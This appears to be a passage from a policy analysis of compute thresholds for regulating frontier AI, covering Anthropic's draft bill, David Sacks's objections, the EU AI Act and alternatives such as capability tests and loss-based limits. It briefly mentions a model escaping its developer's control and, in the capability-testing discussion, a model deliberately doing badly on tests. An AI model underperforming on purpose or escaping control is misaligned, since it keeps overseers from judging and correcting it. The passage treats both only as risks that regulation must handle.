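Anthropic had already been arguing for a lower American cutoff. In June 2026 the company published a policy framework that called for government authority to block risky models, according to *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (Constantin, 2026). By October it was showing members of Congress a draft bill, which an Anthropic spokesperson said "represents the proposals" in the framework (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). The proposed rules would apply to large developers whose models pass 10²⁵ FLOP.

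As Heim and Koessler recommend, the draft uses compute as a filter and tests to decide what happens next. Independent evaluators would examine companies and their models, and have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

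David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects mainly to the cutoff. In an October post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asks whether 10²⁵ is still the frontier and predicts that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He allows that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that the rules would give large companies an advantage because they could absorb the costs more easily than small ones.

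EconoTimes also reports that the proposed cutoff is about a hundredth of the 10²⁷ FLOP associated with leading models. Kaplan's statement, published four days after Sacks's remarks, casts doubt on that comparison and favours Anthropic on this point. If some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, they used less than ten times the proposed cutoff.

Sacks has a better case about the future. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that the processors for a 10²⁵ run would cost about $7 million, and that the compute a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, the cost would fall to about $3 million by the end of 2026 and $1.6 million by the end of 2028. Staff, experiments and failed runs cost extra, but many startups could afford such a run. A minimum company size would protect them while they were small, but the extent of that protection would depend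 on where lawmakers set the minimum.

Some AI safety advocates dislike the draft for the opposite reason. They argue that its conditions would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*), and Anthropic has said it will revise the bill. Changing the compute cutoff would not answer their complaint, which is about what the government can do once it finds a risk.

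The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, rejects any permanent compute cutoff. It argues that the existing cutoffs have no strong technical basis, noting that no model on the market had crossed 10²⁶ when Biden's order introduced that cutoff. It also argues that training compute is a poor measure of reasoning models, which do much of their computation while answering questions. It wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly.

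The AI Act already contains part of this idea, since it defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models and lets the Commission change the compute cutoff as technology improves. Heim and Koessler conclude that, if the Act is read this way, the cutoff should move with the frontier.

A definition that moves with the frontier keeps the number of regulated models manageable, but it makes sense only if danger is relative. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safer because a rival company releases a better model. Society's defenses might improve in the meantime, but a regulator would have to check that they had. A moving cutoff also makes planning harder, because a company may not know how large its competitors' next training runs will be. The Center for Data Innovation's version avoids treating danger as relative if its list of dangerous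 capabilities stays fixed while the tests improve, but it then depends on the tests being good.

### What the alternatives would get wrong

Every alternative to a fixed compute cutoff makes mistakes of its own:

| Criterion | What it would wrongly include | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute cutoff | expensive models with no dangerous abilities | efficient, distilled or specialised models that are dangerous |
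| Cutoff tied to the largest run | leading models, even if all of them are safe | older or smaller models that are still dangerous |
| Capability tests | models that pass a test but can't do the dangerous task in practice | abilities that the testers fail to bring out |
| Developer's revenue | low-risk models from large companies | dangerous models from well-funded companies with few sales |
| Number of users | popular but weak chatbots | dangerous models with few users, including those a company uses only internally |

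Capability tests come closest to measuring the risk, but they are much harder to do than estimating compute. Small changes in a question can change a model's answer, and a failed attempt doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability. A company could also choose easy tests, or a model could deliberately do badly. Test results arrive too late for rules about how to train a model safely, and user numbers arrive even later.

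A limit could also be based on pretraining loss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and wait at each one until they can better understand and monitor their models. Loss reflects improvements in algorithms as well as compute, so a company can't avoid the limit just by training an efficient model with fewer operations. But Kaplan notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model skills such as writing code. A limit based on loss alone would therefore miss dangerous abilities that a model acquired in that stage.

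Lawmakers can combine criteria. Rules that require a model to meet all of them will cover fewer harmless models but miss more dangerous ones. California does this for its heaviest duties, so a company with $400 million in revenue avoids them however much compute it uses. Beyer's 2026 bill requires a model to meet only one criterion, which will miss fewer dangerous models but cover more harmless ones.

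The AI Act instead treats its compute cutoff as a starting point. The Commission can add a model below the cutoff after considering its abilities, its number of users and other factors, and a developer can argue that a model above the cutoff should be exempt. This takes more work than applying a fixed cutoff, but it handles efficient models better. A Claude model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, but to get an exemption in the EU, Anthropic would have to show that the model did not pose a systemic risk.
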